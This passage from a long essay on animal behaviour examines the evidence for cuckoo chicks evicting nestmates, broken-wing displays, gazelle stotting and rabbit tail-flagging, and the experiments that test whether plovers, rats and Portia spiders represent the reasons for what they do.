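A parasitic chick can benefit from sharing the nest. In about a third of the bird species that always lay in other birds' nests, the chicks don't kill their nestmates. One of these species is the brown-headed cowbird of North America. Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004), in *Broad parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that cowbird chicks got more food and grew faster with host young than alone. Three chicks beg more than one, so the parents bring more food, and the cowbird takes most of the extra. Hauber told innovations report, in *Parasitic cowbirds thrive with a less ruthless strategy than cuckoos*, that a cowbird with two nestmates got over 50% of the feedings, compared with the 33% it would get from an equal split.

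Gloag and colleagues turned this into a model. For a single parasite with *N* host chicks,

food = *P* × (1 − e^(−*m*(*N* + *b*))) / (1 + *N*/*c*)

*P* is the most food the parents could bring. The part in brackets after it is the fraction they do bring, which rises with begging and then levels off. In it, *b* is how strongly the parasite's begging affects the parents, compared with a host chick's, and *m* sets how readily they respond. The last part divides up the food, and *c* is how likely the parasite is to win each item, compared with a host chick. The table shows the parasite's food as a percentage of *P*, using *m* = 0.5, as Gloag and colleagues do, and invented values for *b* and *c*.

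| Parasite chick | Alone | With two host chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Begs and competes like a host chick (*b* = 1, *c* = 1) | 39% | 26% |
| Begs like a host chick, competes four times as well (*b* = 1, *c* = 4) | 39% | 52% |
| Begs and competes four times as well (*b* = 4, *c* = 4) | 86% | 63% |

Nestmates help only the chick in the middle row, which is good at grabbing food but poor at getting the parents to fetch it. But the common cuckoo's begging calls can make reed warblers bring as much food as they would for a whole brood of their own, so nestmates have little to add. They also added little in redstart nests. *Rearing a virulent common cuckoo is not extra costly* (Samaš, Rutila and colleagues, 2018) reports about 11.5 feeding visits an hour to lone cuckoos and 11.8 to cuckoos and redstart chicks sharing a nest.

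Whether a parasitic chick does better alone can depend on the host, even within one parasite species. In Argentina, Gloag and colleagues placed shiny cowbird chicks, either alone or with host chicks, in the nests of two host species. In the nests of house wrens, which are much smaller than cowbirds, cowbirds raised with host chicks grew faster than those raised alone. In the nests of chalk-browed mockingbirds, which are much larger than cowbirds, 6 of the 14 cowbirds raised with host chicks died from causes other than predation, compared with none of the 14 raised alone. Parents of both species brought more food to mixed broods, but the cowbird got enough of it to benefit only in wren nests.

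These results don't undermine the explanation of eviction in cuckoos, but they show that "rivals eat the food" isn't enough to establish it, because by the same reasoning we would have expected brown-headed cowbirds to kill their nestmates too.

### Why the hatchling?

A female cuckoo usually removes one or two host eggs when she lays her own, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*. According to Anderson and colleagues, hosts typically abandon a clutch that consists of a single foreign egg. So although she could presumably remove all the host eggs and spare her chick from throwing them out, her own egg would then probably have nobody to incubate it.

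Deserting a nest that has lost eggs makes sense for the hosts, because below some number of eggs the brood is no longer worth the effort and the parents do better to start again. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts*, cite studies of cowbird hosts in which desertion became more common as eggs disappeared. Their own fieldwork in China, on a songbird called the grey bushchat, offers only indirect support. The birds abandoned 14 of the 16 nests that held one or two eggs when cuckoos parasitised them, but only 8 of the 50 that held four or five. Most of the small clutches were unfinished rather than reduced by egg loss, so the bushchats may have been responding to how much they had already invested.

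The risk of desertion doesn't stop the mother from clearing the nest later. When researchers in the experiments emptied nests just as the cuckoo hatched, the foster parents went on to raise the lone chick. An adult cuckoo is also strong enough to clear a nest. Zhang, Santema and colleagues, in *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings*, describe one that threw out a whole brood of Daurian redstarts. The hosts then built a new nest, and the cuckoo laid in it. To help her own chick this way, a mother would have to return at hatching, but Jenner's observations suggest that some cuckoo eggs hatch after the adults have left the country.

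The chick could also wait until it was bigger, but Anderson and colleagues argue that it would suffer too much from competition in the meantime. That is plausible, and the host chicks would be growing heavier too. Jenner saw a cuckoo that hatched five days after its nestmate and couldn't lift the older chick out until the cuckoo was two days old. But the sharing experiment kept the cuckoos and redstarts together for the rest of their time in the nest, so it didn't measure how a few days of sharing would affect a chick that then cleared the nest. The claim about timing has the least direct support of those that make up the rationale.

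### Present benefit and past selection

The experiments show that a cuckoo chick today benefits from having the nest to itself, at least with some hosts. A free-floating rationale also depends on what eviction did for earlier generations. The "non-evictors" in the experiments were ordinary cuckoos with nothing to evict, so none of these studies compared cuckoos that inherit the urge to evict with cuckoos that lack it. The studies also followed the chicks only until they fledged or shortly afterward, before they bred.

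The benefit may also have changed since eviction first appeared. Gloag and colleagues point out that parasites can gain or lose begging abilities depending on whether they have nestmates. Cuckoos that always grow up alone don't need to compete well for food. Today's cuckoos may fare badly alongside nestmates partly because their ancestors had been evicting for so long. If so, the experiments overstate what the earliest evictors gained.

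Anderson and colleagues say that biologists poorly understand how eviction evolved. They discuss a suggestion from Manuel Soler that it depends on how hosts feed their young. Some birds favour the largest chicks and let the smallest starve, so a large parasite could get enough food without evicting its nestmates. Others share food evenly or even favour chicks in poor condition, so a cuckoo gains little by begging harder. On this view, eviction evolved in cuckoos that used hosts of the second kind. Food would still be the reason for eviction, but the explanation would also depend on how hosts fed their young when eviction evolved, which an experiment on one present-day host can't test.

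If cuckoos and their hosts have changed little over the last few hundred years, a chick that failed to evict would have suffered about as much then as now, and selection would have worked against any inherited tendency to leave the eggs alone. For the more distant past, the best evidence may be the hollow that Jenner found in the chick's back. It suits the load the chick has to carry and fills in as the urge to evict fades, which would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had never favoured eviction. But the hollow would look the same whether eviction first helped chicks by getting them more food or in some other way.

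## What are broken-wing displays and stotting for?

Researchers tested the cuckoo's rationale by emptying nests and filling them again. They can't so easily make a plover stop feigning injury, or make a gazelle leap when it would otherwise run. Biologists therefore mostly compare species that have the behaviour with species that lack it, or individuals that do it more with individuals that do it less. These comparisons have made them fairly confident about why birds feign injury, but they still disagree about why gazelles stot, or leap with stiff legs.

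### Which birds feign injury?

The accepted rationale for the broken-wing display is that it lures predators away from eggs and chicks. If that is right, the display should be most common where luring predators away helps most. For *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution* (2022), de Framond, Brumm and colleagues searched the literature and surveyed ornithologists and experienced birdwatchers, and found the display in 285 species from 52 families. Some ducks, quail and New World warblers perform it, as well as the plovers and other shorebirds with which naturalists had mainly linked it. The 52 families are so scattered across the bird family tree that the display probably evolved several times.

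The separate origins make the comparison more informative. If all 285 species had inherited the display from one ancestor, they might have inherited many other traits from it too, and the list would amount to little more than one observation. De Framond and colleagues matched each species with its closest relative with no reported display, and used a statistical model that accounts for how closely species are related. They predicted how each of 16 traits and conditions would be associated with the display, then tested those predictions. Eight showed an association, but only four in the predicted direction.

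| Trait or condition | Display should be | Display was |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding farther from the equator | more common | more common |
| Well-hidden nest | less common | less common |
| Long incubation | less common | less common |
| Only one parent incubates | more common | more common |
| Dense habitat | less common | more common |
| Parents mob predators | less common | more common |
| Chicks well developed at hatching | more common | less common |
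| More than one brood a season | less common | more common |

The results for mobbing and for type of chick narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The other eight traits, including clutch size, lifespan and whether the nest is on or near the ground, showed no association with the display. The nest result is surprising because people usually describe the display as a trick of ground-nesting birds.

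Latitude was the strongest predictor of whether a species feigns injury. In the matched sample, about 34% of the species whose ranges stay within 30 degrees of the equator do so, compared with about 60% of those whose ranges reach 50 degrees or more. Feigning injury only works on a predator that can see it, and biologists think nest predators on the ground hunt mainly at night in the tropics and more by day farther north and south. But breeding seasons are also shorter at higher latitudes, so a pair that loses its brood has less time to start another and more reason to take risks for the one it has. Under both explanations the display protects the brood, and latitude alone can't distinguish between them.

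The prediction about habitat came from the idea that birds in open country see a predator early enough to leave the nest and perform somewhere else. One could have argued the opposite just as easily. In dense cover, a parent may not notice a predator until it is very close, and a parent that can no longer slip away unseen needs a trick more. That argument fits the result, but anyone who adopts it after seeing the result needs new data to test it. The effect was also small, with about 47% of species in the more open habitats feigning injury, compared with 51% in the densest.

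Among species that mob predators, 69% also feign injury, compared with 47% of other species. De Framond and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a bird that drives predators off has less need to lure them away. The difference may partly reflect how closely people have watched each species. The researchers assumed that a species didn't mob if its published description didn't mention mobbing, and that it didn't feign injury if nobody had reported it, so a little-studied bird could be recorded as doing neither. They checked for this by repeating the analysis with only species whose clutch size is known, since anyone who counted the eggs must have approached the nest and would probably have set off any display. The other associations held up, but the one with mobbing became too uncertain to rely on.

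A comparative study like this can show that a behaviour keeps evolving under similar conditions, which would be unlikely if it were an accident of one lineage. It can't always show what causes what. Heavy predation, for example, may favour both short incubation and feigned injury without either affecting the other. Each prediction also depended on both the rationale and an assumption about when luring a predator works best. The four reversed results therefore count mainly against those assumptions and don't show that the display has some other purpose.

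### Do the displays save nests?

If the display protects the brood, parents that perform it well should lose fewer nests. The ornithologist Ingvar Byrkjedal looked for this effect in two ground-nesting species on a mountain plateau in Norway, where the main predators were foxes, ravens and gulls. *Antipredator Behavior and Breeding Success in Greater Golden-Plover and Eurasian Dotterel* (Byrkjedal 1987) describes how, over seven summers, he walked up to nests, recorded what the parent did, and returned later to see whether the eggs had survived. He was standing in for a ground predator, and when he put a stuffed fox near a few of the nests and broods, the birds reacted to it as they did to him.

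Some parents flew off as though they could barely stay in the air. Others ran along the ground like rodents or flapped about on it as though injured. Byrkjedal estimated that 54% of golden-plover nests with ground displays survived incubation, compared with 27% of those where he saw only flight displays. For dotterels, the figures were 88% and 2%.

These percentages look more precise than they are, because Byrkjedal calculated them from daily losses. Over all the dotterel nests, for example, predators robbed 16 nests in 630.5 nest-days (one nest-day is one nest followed for one day), or about 2.5% a day. Incubation takes about 25 days, and 0.975^25 is about 0.53, so roughly 53% of dotterel nests should last until hatching. By the same method, the 2% for flight displays corresponds to losing about 14% of nests a day, which two early robberies in 14 nest-days would produce. The comparison covered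 only 17 dotterel nests.

The way the nests were sorted is also a problem. The researcher made more visits to nests that survived longer, and so had more chances to see the parent display on the ground at least once. Those nests would therefore tend to end up in the "ground display" group even if the displays did nothing. Neither species feigned injury when ravens or gulls flew over. Golden-plovers flattened themselves, and dotterels ran a short distance and exposed the white under their tails. A ground display could have protected eggs from foxes, but it is unlikely to explain a difference in losses to birds.

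Byrkjedal's records of distance give a better idea of when the display is useful. Dotterels displayed as they left the nest all 41 times they stayed until he was within five metres, and sneaked away without displaying all 49 times they left earlier. Nests where a parent sneaked away at least once also survived better than nests where none did, though that comparison has the same problem with repeated visits.

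Byrkjedal explains the pattern by how the risk changes as the predator approaches. While the predator is far away, a bird can leave unseen, and eggs without a parent are hard to find. A trained dog used to locate nests for the study found only those with a bird on them. Parents still don't always leave early, because uncovered eggs get cold and ravens and gulls might spot them. At middle distances, the predator might notice the bird leaving, so it is safer to sit still. Once the predator is about to find the nest anyway, the parent has little to lose by drawing attention to itself, so it displays as a last resort.

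The display also depends on some birds really being injured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fox gains 20 times as much energy from catching an adult bird as it uses in a short chase, and that it always catches an injured one. Chasing fluttering birds is then worthwhile as long as more than one in 20 is really injured. If nearly all were feigning, foxes would do better to ignore the display, or even to search the ground where it started.

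### Why would a gazelle leap instead of run?

A gazelle that stots springs into the air with all four legs stiff and straight. It often does this when a predator is near, although leaping makes it easier to see and takes time and energy that it could spend on running away. In 1986 the biologist Tim Caro reviewed the proposed explanations and tested some of them on Thomson's gazelles in East Africa. There were at least 11, according to Corliss (1986), in *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts*. Five of them make predictions that differ enough to test:

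| What stotting might do | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Tell the predator that the gazelle has seen it | Gazelles stot mainly at predators that rely on surprise, and those predators give up |
| Advertise that the gazelle is hard to catch | Fit gazelles stot more than weak ones, mainly at predators that run their prey down, and those predators choose gazelles that stot less |
| Warn other gazelles | Gazelles stot more when relatives are nearby, and not when alone |
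| Confuse the pursuer | Gazelles stot in groups, and predators do worse when more of the group stots |
| Let the gazelle see further | Gazelles stot in tall grass, and stop once they have located the predator |

*Antelope pronking* (2013), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, mentions another possibility, that a young gazelle may stot to let its mother know that something has disturbed it. That could be true of fawns, but it doesn't explain why adults stot. Stotting also doesn't seem to be just a good way of getting over obstacles, because Thomson's gazelles don't stot when a predator is within about 40 metres, which is when a fast escape matters most.

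Caro watched gazelles stot on more than 200 occasions, usually at a cheetah or at Caro himself. Cheetahs stalk their prey and need to get close before they attack. They often gave up after a gazelle stotted, and nobody had yet seen a predator catch a stotting gazelle. Caro concluded that adults stot to tell the cheetah it has been seen. He thought there was too little evidence to decide whether stotting also advertises health, warns other gazelles or keeps the herd together.

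The cheetahs' behaviour fits Caro's conclusion, but it doesn't prove that stotting made them give up. A gazelle that stots at a cheetah has already noticed it, often from some way off, so the hunt would probably fail even if the gazelle didn't stot. The cheetah might give up because the gazelle is staring at it or moving away. To separate these possibilities, one would have to compare gazelles that stotted with gazelles that didn't, all of which had noticed a cheetah at the same distance.

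### What keeps a signal honest?

If stotting advertises fitness, predators must be able to rely on it. Biologists call a signal honest when it reliably accompanies what it signals, whether or not the animal means to tell the truth. The puzzle is why weak gazelles don't stot as much as strong ones, since they have even more to gain from discouraging a chase.

The answer may lie in the cost, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that wild dogs chase 60% of the gazelles that don't stot but only 20% of those that do, and that they kill a weak gazelle in 30% of chases. The chance that a weak gazelle dies in an encounter is the chance of a chase times the chance that the chase succeeds:

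without stotting: 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%

with stotting, if leaping costs nothing: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

At these odds a weak gazelle should bluff. Bluffing stops helping only if leaping tires or slows the gazelle so much that the dogs would kill it in more than 90% of chases, because 0.20 × 0.90 is again 18%. In this example stotting cuts the chance of a chase to a third, so it helps a gazelle as long as it less than triples the animal's risk of dying if chased. The signal stays honest if leaping more than triples that risk for weak gazelles but not for strong ones. The biologist Amotz Zahavi called this kind of signal a handicap, because the burden it puts on the signaller makes it believable.

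That is a very large disadvantage. A simpler possibility is that a weak gazelle can't leap as high, as often or for as long as a strong one. Biologists call a signal an index when physical limits like these prevent an animal from faking it. A predator could then learn something about a gazelle's strength from how vigorously it stots, even if weak gazelles stot as well as they can. Either kind of signal also benefits the predator, which avoids chases it would probably lose.

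*Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* (Huang and Caro, 2023) describes two clearer cases of signals that seem to discourage predators. Brown hares stand upright when a fox comes near. They did so on 31 of the 32 occasions when a fox was between 20 and 50 metres away, and the fox attacked none of those 31 hares. But hares don't stand up for dogs, which run their prey down and so don't depend on surprise. Standing therefore seems to signal to the fox that the hare has seen it. Skylarks sing while a merlin, a small falcon, is chasing them, and singing in flight takes a lot of energy. Merlins chased poor singers for longer and were more likely to catch them, so the song seems to signal that the lark is fit.

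### Cheetahs and wild dogs

Stotting is harder to put in a single category. In 1988 FitzGibbon and Fanshawe reported that the same gazelles were far more likely to stot at African wild dogs, which chase their prey over long distances, than at cheetahs. This is evidence that Caro's explanation is incomplete, because dogs that are already chasing a herd in the open lose little when a gazelle notices them.

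The dogs also tended to choose gazelles that stotted at lower rates. Among the gazelles they chased, those that escaped were more likely to have stotted, and had stotted for longer, than those that were killed. Gazelles stotted less at dogs in the dry season, when food is scarce and they are probably in poor condition, than in the wet season. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe suggested that stotting is an honest signal of a gazelle's ability to outrun predators, and that wild dogs take it into account.

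On Why Evolution Is True, Coyne called the data "scanty" and the results "barely significant", while granting that this kind of fieldwork is very hard. He also interpreted the study differently, as supporting both the idea that stotting signals to predators that they have been seen, which he found the most believable, and the idea that it confuses them, which he didn't believe "for a second". The evidence for confusion was that dogs were less likely to make a kill when more of the gazelles they were pursuing stotted, but that would also happen if some herds contained more fit animals than others.

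The same difficulty affects the comparison between gazelles that escaped and gazelles that died. Fit gazelles can probably both leap more and run faster, so they would stot longer and escape more often even if wild dogs had never paid attention to stotting. The dogs' choice of gazelles is better evidence, because they made it before the outcome of the chase was known. But dogs might recognise a weak gazelle by the way it runs, and the weak gazelle might also happen to stot less. Stotting would then be a by-product of good condition, or have some other use. The seasonal change shows that stotting varies with condition, as an honest signal should, but not that predators respond to it.

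Huang and Caro now list stotting as both a signal to stalking predators that the gazelle has seen them and a signal of fitness to predators that give chase. They recommend that researchers separate the two by measuring how much energy a signal uses and how predators react to it, and they note that few studies have measured energy use. If both explanations are right, "gazelles stot to discourage predators" is true but covers two different reasons. A gazelle need only have seen a cheetah to discourage it, but must be hard to catch to discourage a wild dog.

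The broken-wing display has fewer serious competing explanations than stotting. A bird that feigns injury flies off once it has led the predator away, and some of Byrkjedal's dotterels came back and started again when he didn't follow them. Useless floundering by a parent torn between fleeing and staying would not explain this behaviour. The display also looks like an injury, which would tempt a predator but would be a strange way to warn a mate. Stotting is harder to interpret from its form, because a high leap is equally visible to cheetahs, wild dogs and the rest of the herd. Biologists have largely settled what the broken-wing display is for, although they have only weak evidence of how many nests it saves. They have reasonable evidence that stotting affects predators, but they have not settled what predators learn from it.

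### Seven explanations for a white tail

Comparing many species might help to separate these rival explanations. In *Adaptive significance of antipredator behaviour in artiodactyls*, Caro (2004) compared 17 antipredator behaviours across 200 species of the group that includes gazelles and deer. But such comparisons don't always single out one explanation. In hoofed mammals, raising a conspicuous tail is more common in species that stalking predators hunt, which suggests a signal to the predator, but also in species that live in medium-sized groups or open country, which suggests a signal to other members of the group.

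Another approach is to test all the explanations together in one species. Huang, Sparke and Caro (2025), in *The Adaptive Significance of Tail‐Flagging*, did this with wild rabbits around Bristol, England. Rabbits sometimes "flag", raising the tail to show its white underside. The researchers listed seven explanations for flagging and worked out what each predicts at four stages, from before the rabbit sees a predator until after it stops running. They then recorded 2,169 escapes. Most were from a person walking towards the rabbit, but the researchers also pulled a trolley across the field, either empty or carrying a stuffed fox, marten or rabbit, and watched eight attacks by live buzzards.

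The clearest result was that 84% of the rabbits that fled alone flagged their tails, which they would have had no reason to do if flagging served only to keep a fleeing group together. Flagging also does not seem to signal alertness to hidden predators. Before seeing any threat, 6% of alert rabbits flagged, compared with 11% of rabbits that were feeding, resting or otherwise occupied.

A rabbit that flags before running seems to be warning its young. When a person approached, 22% of adults with young rabbits nearby flagged before fleeing, compared with 7% of adults without. The figures for the stuffed fox were 38% and 10%. No adult flagged at the empty trolley. Huang and colleagues conclude that flagging stops being an alarm once the rabbit is running. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because adults with young nearby also flagged more often while running from people, though not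 from the other threats.

They suggest that flagging during the escape may instead advertise fitness, as stotting might. Rabbits that flagged while running alone from a person averaged 4.4 metres a second, compared with 3.2 for those that didn't flag. Rabbits with severe myxomatosis, a viral disease that makes the eyes swell, flagged less than healthy ones. But only nine of the lone rabbits had severe symptoms, and the diseased rabbits were no slower than the others. They may have flagged less because they couldn't see what was coming.

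Huang and colleagues also reject the explanation Caro had favoured for stotting, that the signal tells a predator it has been seen. They reasoned that rabbits should then flag more at a fox, which stalks its prey, than at a marten, which often chases it. Among lone rabbits, 4 of 25 flagged at the stuffed fox before running, and 2 of 31 at the stuffed marten. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the predicted direction, and a test with six flagging rabbits could easily miss a real effect. The rabbits also may not have recognised the marten as a predator, since martens are rare in southern Britain and the rabbits let the stuffed one come about as close as the empty trolley before they fled.

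If flagging advertises fitness, predators should also give up sooner when a rabbit flags. The experiments couldn't test this because the person or trolley stopped as soon as the rabbit began to run.

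## Does the animal have the reason itself?

An adult rabbit that flags its tail before it runs seems to be warning its young, but it needn't represent that reason. A rule such as "flag when something big approaches and young rabbits are near" would produce the same behaviour. To find out whether an animal represents the reason, researchers need situations in which following the rule and acting on the reason would lead to different behaviour.

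Intuition is a poor guide to whether an animal has the reason itself. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, points out that people who watch films of moving triangles and circles often attribute intentions to the shapes. She objects that Dennett and Donald Griffin, a zoologist who wanted biologists to study animal consciousness, both assume that some animal behaviour shouldn't be described in terms of beliefs and desires, but neither adequately explains how to tell which.

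### Ristau's plovers

According to Veit, in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, the psychologist Carolyn Ristau became interested in plovers at a workshop where Dennett said that birds feigning injury were simply performing innate responses. In her field experiments, published in 1991, people walked towards the eggs or chicks of piping plovers and Wilson's plovers while observers recorded what the parents did. Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explains that a bird trying to lead an intruder away should move in a direction that would take a follower farther from the nest, check whether the intruder is following, and change its behaviour if not.

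In 44 of the 45 cases that Ristau studied in detail, the bird displayed in front of the person, where she could see it. The birds walked or flew to another place before displaying, and in all 13 cases where they flew, they landed closer to the person. If each flight had been equally likely to take the bird closer or farther away, the chance of all 13 taking it closer would have been about 1 in 8,000.

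While displaying, the birds often turned their heads sharply to point an eye back at the person. When the person didn't follow, more than half stopped displaying and went back towards her. Most of the others carried on or displayed more vigorously, and only one in six gave up. Veit reports that the birds never went back when the person did follow.

The display is also not an automatic response to someone near the nest. In one series of experiments, piping plovers performed it in only 40% of direct approaches. They often stayed low and quiet, which made them very hard to see against the sand.

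Two other experiments tested what plovers notice about people. In one, two differently dressed people took turns walking the same path, about 20 metres from the nests on average, and sat down for a while on the way. One looked towards the dunes, where the nests were, and the other looked out to sea. The plovers stayed off their nests for longer when the person was looking towards the dunes. In the other, some people walked past at a distance while others went up to the nest and stood over it. Later, when everyone kept a safe distance, the plovers were more agitated by the people who had threatened the nest.

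Ristau concluded that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. She returned to the experiments in a 2025 article in *Adaptive Behavior* and, according to Veit's reply, defended that conclusion again. By then she also required that the bird behave flexibly in other circumstances. Her example was the killdeer, a related plover, which rarely feigns injury for a grazing cow. A cow might step on the eggs but wouldn't chase an injured bird, and the killdeer may instead fly at its face and startle it into changing course.

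Ristau credits the bird only with wanting the predator to be somewhere else, whereas the bird in Dennett's soliloquy wants the predator to believe that it is injured. Even if she is right, most of the rationale is still free-floating, including the fact that the trick works because predators like easy meals. The experiment with the two people comes closest to showing that plovers know something about what others can see, but Ristau accepts that the birds could have been responding to the position of the person's head or body. A bird can treat a large animal that faces the nest as more dangerous than one that faces the sea without having any concept of seeing.

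A few rules could also produce most of the displaying. Suppose that when a large animal comes close to the nest, the bird flies in front of it and then flutters away from the nest. If the animal doesn't follow, the bird goes back and starts again. A bird that followed these rules would have to keep looking back at the animal, because its next move would depend on where the animal was. It would adjust its behaviour until it got a certain result, as a thermostat does, but Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, denies that such adjustment is enough for acting on a reason.

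Ristau's results are strong evidence against a rigid routine that runs to its end once triggered. They also count against the idea that the bird is merely floundering, since a floundering bird would be unlikely to fly towards the intruder every time. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that the bird follows a good set of rules. Stieg (2011), in *The Intentionality of Plover Cognitive States*, argues that the plovers' behaviour is complex and flexible enough to justify attributing real mental states to them, but rule-following behaviour can be complex and flexible too. Veit goes further and treats the experiments as strong evidence that plovers consciously control their actions. Ristau's three original tests can't show that, because an unconscious bird that monitored the intruder and adjusted its display could pass them all.

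Some of the most striking evidence comes from single events. One plover, which had already lost part of its clutch, flew just in front of a dog until the dog had followed it into the water, then circled back to its nest. Another parent searched for more than 15 minutes above a loudspeaker playing chicks' distress calls, then flew straight to a different place, where the researchers had put a loudspeaker a few days earlier, and searched there. The second bird probably remembered the place, since no sound was coming from it. But Bennett (1990) warns in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that we can't interpret one-off episodes and have to study how an animal responds to whole classes of situations. The first bird may have planned to get the dog wet, or it may just have flown away from the nest in a direction that happened to lead to the sea.

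### The rat and the lever

*How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) describes a further difficulty. An animal's behavior shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Psychologists who study rats have dealt with this by changing only what the rat wants or only what it thinks.

The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed, which Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the goal criterion) and on whether the action still causes the outcome (the instrumental criterion).

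Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. It might press because it represents the food as something it wants and pressing as the way to get it. Or it might press out of habit, because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the press. The habit has a reason, but that reason lies in the rat's past, much as the reason for the cuckoo's pushing lies in the past of its lineage.

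Outcome devaluation tests the goal criterion. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The researchers then let the rat have as much as it wants of one reward, say the pellets. If the rat represents what each action brings, it should now press the lever less but keep pulling the chain. The test uses two rewards because a rat with a full stomach might do less of everything.

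Researchers usually give no reward during the test. Otherwise the rat could press, find the pellets unappealing and learn on the spot to stop, even if it hadn't represented the pellets beforehand. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a recent experiment of this kind. Before each test, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had worked for in training or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

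The result can depend on how long the training lasts. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats that had had 16 training sessions pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats that had had 31 sessions did not. The press that a rat first makes in order to get food can later become a habit, and nobody could tell which it was from watching the rat press the lever once. (Rats that had had only two or eight sessions also failed the test, so early training doesn't guarantee that a rat acts for the sake of the food.)

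To test the instrumental criterion, researchers leave the food as attractive as before and change what produces it. They might deliver it whether or not the rat presses, or arrange that pressing cancels it. Hurley compares how pressing and a simpler behaviour, approaching the place where food usually arrives, respond to the two kinds of change:

| Change | Approaching the food site | Pressing the lever |
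|---|---|---|
| Researchers make the food unattractive by pairing it with nausea | Declines at once | Declines only after the rat has tasted the food again |
| The behaviour no longer helps the rat to get food | Continues | Declines |

Approaching the food site meets the goal criterion but not the instrumental one. The rat associates the place with food, so the place becomes less attractive when the food does, and the rat doesn't need to represent approaching as a way of getting anything. Outcome devaluation alone therefore can't show that an animal acts in order to get a result. The delay in the lever pressing is stranger, because the rat avoids the food site, and so has in some sense learned that the food is bad, but keeps working for the food until it has tasted it again.

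Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that fails the instrumental criterion. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The researchers cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the pigeon went back to pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

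Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had defended animals that behave like this. In a similar experiment, where approaching a bowl made chicks lose the food, they still got it about 30% of the time, and that might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the cycle rules this out. The pecking returns because the pigeon gets food by *not* pecking, which should weaken a belief that pecking produces food.

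Okasha thinks Dickinson's instrumental criterion is too strict, as Allen and Bekoff did. An animal needs to learn what its actions cause to reason that "if I were to do x, I would get y". But it might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason this way.

This objection is right if the question is only whether the animal represents a reason. A plover might inherit an inner state that represents the intruder being gone, and that state might drive the display even if the bird could never learn from experience that the display had stopped working. Such a bird would fail the instrumental criterion. Heyes and Dickinson would ask how anyone could tell it apart from a bird with no such state, since selection can make either behave sensibly. Meeting both criteria is therefore good evidence that an animal represents a reason, but failing the instrumental criterion is only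 weak evidence that it doesn't.

Okasha suggests counting behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other explanation is feasible. He admits that this criterion is vaguer. It also makes the answer depend on how good researchers are at thinking of other explanations.

### A spider that seems to plan

*Portia* spiders, jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, show how easily people can miss a simpler explanation. When a *Portia* can't reach its prey directly, it may take a long detour during which it loses sight of the prey. Okasha, following Barrett (2011), says experiments have shown that the spider doesn't plan this route, even though it seems to study the terrain before setting off. On this account, it chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this simple rule takes it to the prey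 by the most direct route.

The detour experiments suggest something less simple. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an early one, in which researchers put prey in one of two trays, each reachable only by climbing a bent metal rod. A spider looked around from a pedestal between the trays, then climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey. It did this even when it had to walk away from the prey, which it could no longer see from the ground.

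*Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a later version with tighter controls. From the top of a tower, the spider could see lures made from prey spiders in one place and dead leaves of a similar size in another. A separate path led to each. The apparatus stood in shallow water, which *Portia* avoids, so the only dry route to the lures began with climbing down and walking directly away from them. The review treats this and similar experiments as evidence that *Portia* can decide on a detour before starting it.

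*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that researchers also tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. One path led to a box containing a dead spider and the other to an empty box, and the spiders could neither see nor smell the prey from the bottom of the tower. Most still took the correct path, and the result was statistically significant for every species. A rule that used only what the spider could see at each moment wouldn't explain this, because the prey was out of sight by the time the spider reached the paths. The spider must have kept some information from its time on the tower.

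The spider may not have kept much in memory. On the way down, the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path. A spider could do that by remembering only where to go first and then following a rule. Horizontal lines might even help while it is still on the tower, by guiding its eyes along the path between the prey and the starting point. This would fit a study of *Portia fimbriata*, quoted in the same review, according to which the spider "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route". Okasha is therefore right that a simple rule can produce much of what looks like foresight, but wrong that there is no planning.

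Biologists also disagree about which explanation to assume by default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that they should start from what they already know about the animal rather than automatically assume the simplest mechanism. Jumping spiders see very well, and along with wolf spiders they have the largest brain regions for learning and memory of any arachnids. *Portia* also hunts prey that behave in many different ways. These facts make complex cognition a reasonable starting assumption for *Portia*, though they don't show what a particular spider stores on the tower.

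### Separating the rule from the reason

The experiments on pigeons, rats and spiders all change the animal's situation so that the rule and the represented reason predict different behaviour. This is necessary because, as Heyes and Dickinson point out, evolution has adapted animals to their natural surroundings, so behaviour there will look rational whether or not the animal represents a reason for it. Researchers can make pecking cancel the food, for example, or hide the prey before the spider chooses a path. The same method would work on a trained policy.

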